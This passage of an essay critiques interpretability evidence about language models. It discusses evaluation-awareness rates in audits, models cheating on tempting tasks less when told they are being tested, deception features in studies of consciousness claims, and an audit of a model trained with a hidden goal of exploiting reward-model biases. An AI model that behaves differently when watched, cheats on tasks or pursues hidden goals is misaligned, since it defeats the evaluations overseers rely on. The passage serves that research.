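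The next card, for Mythos 5.2, reports a rate for a whole audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that an investigator model with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected the awareness to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

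Every transcript in such an audit is a test, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate. To turn them into likelihood ratios, researchers would also need scores for real conversations. The rise from 32 to 43 percent could mean that there is more awareness in the newer model, or that the readings detect it more easily there.

A low rate is just as easy to overinterpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives a rate of about 29 percent and suggests that behaviour in the other 71 percent of audit scenarios is more reliable. Whether it is depends on how many cases the readings miss. If the model recognised half of the tests and the readings caught 58 percent of those, with no false alarms, the rate would be 29 percent, but the model would also have recognised the test in about 30 percent of the transcripts without a positive reading.

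cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. One way to study this needs no access to activations. In a quick experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, models worked on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was one environment, and the line announced the test outright, so the result doesn't validate any internal reading. But it does suggest that a wrong reading of test awareness would matter more for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor.

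### Deception features and claims of experience

The most ambitious inference from deception features concerns consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg and colleagues prompted models to attend to their own processing, then asked whether they were subjectively conscious at that moment. In one experiment, the team suppressed or amplified features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception and roleplay. Suppressing them made the model claim experience more often, and amplifying them had the opposite effect.

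We might expect the opposite result if claims of experience were merely roleplay, so the model's usual *denials* could be the roleplay instead. To check whether the features affect honesty in general, Berg and colleagues also steered them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people and models may answer with common misconceptions.

The argument relies heavily on the features' labels. A feature active on text about deception and roleplay might also help produce the standard denials that developers train into chatbots. Suppressing it would then remove the denials, whether they were true or false. The TruthfulQA results don't settle this, because they only cover the features' effect on questions with known answers. A feature could make a model repeat fewer misconceptions and have a quite different effect on what it says about itself.

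Even without deception, a model trained on human writing might output a false claim to be conscious. To calculate a likelihood ratio for experience, researchers would need to know how often suppression produces a "yes" in models that have experiences and in models that don't, and they have no confirmed cases of either.

Other evidence gives reason for caution about self-reports. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like models observing their own internal states. Anthropic also found cases where Mythos 5.1 gave introspective answers that the readings described as a rehearsed performance. These cases point against Berg's interpretation, though they concern a different model and depend on readings that have their own problems.

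### Using readings to direct an investigation

A reading too weak to establish a model's state can still help researchers decide where to look, as a weak abductive inference can in brain imaging. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their conclusion did not depend on the descriptions being reliable.

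Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about these biases from fake documents describing an Oxford study. An AI agent then had to identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

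Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to known biases in the scoring system. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help, because they revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting them.

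The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained information about the fake study. A description that mentioned the study might therefore have come from that information instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the flawed model contained the same information and the aim was to discover it, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model was using the information while it wrote a particular recipe.

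The audit had other limits. The researchers had adjusted the grading to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours agents that can read them. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the fake documents, they often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The results also depended on the choice of layer. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer referred to specific biases but not to the scoring system behind them.
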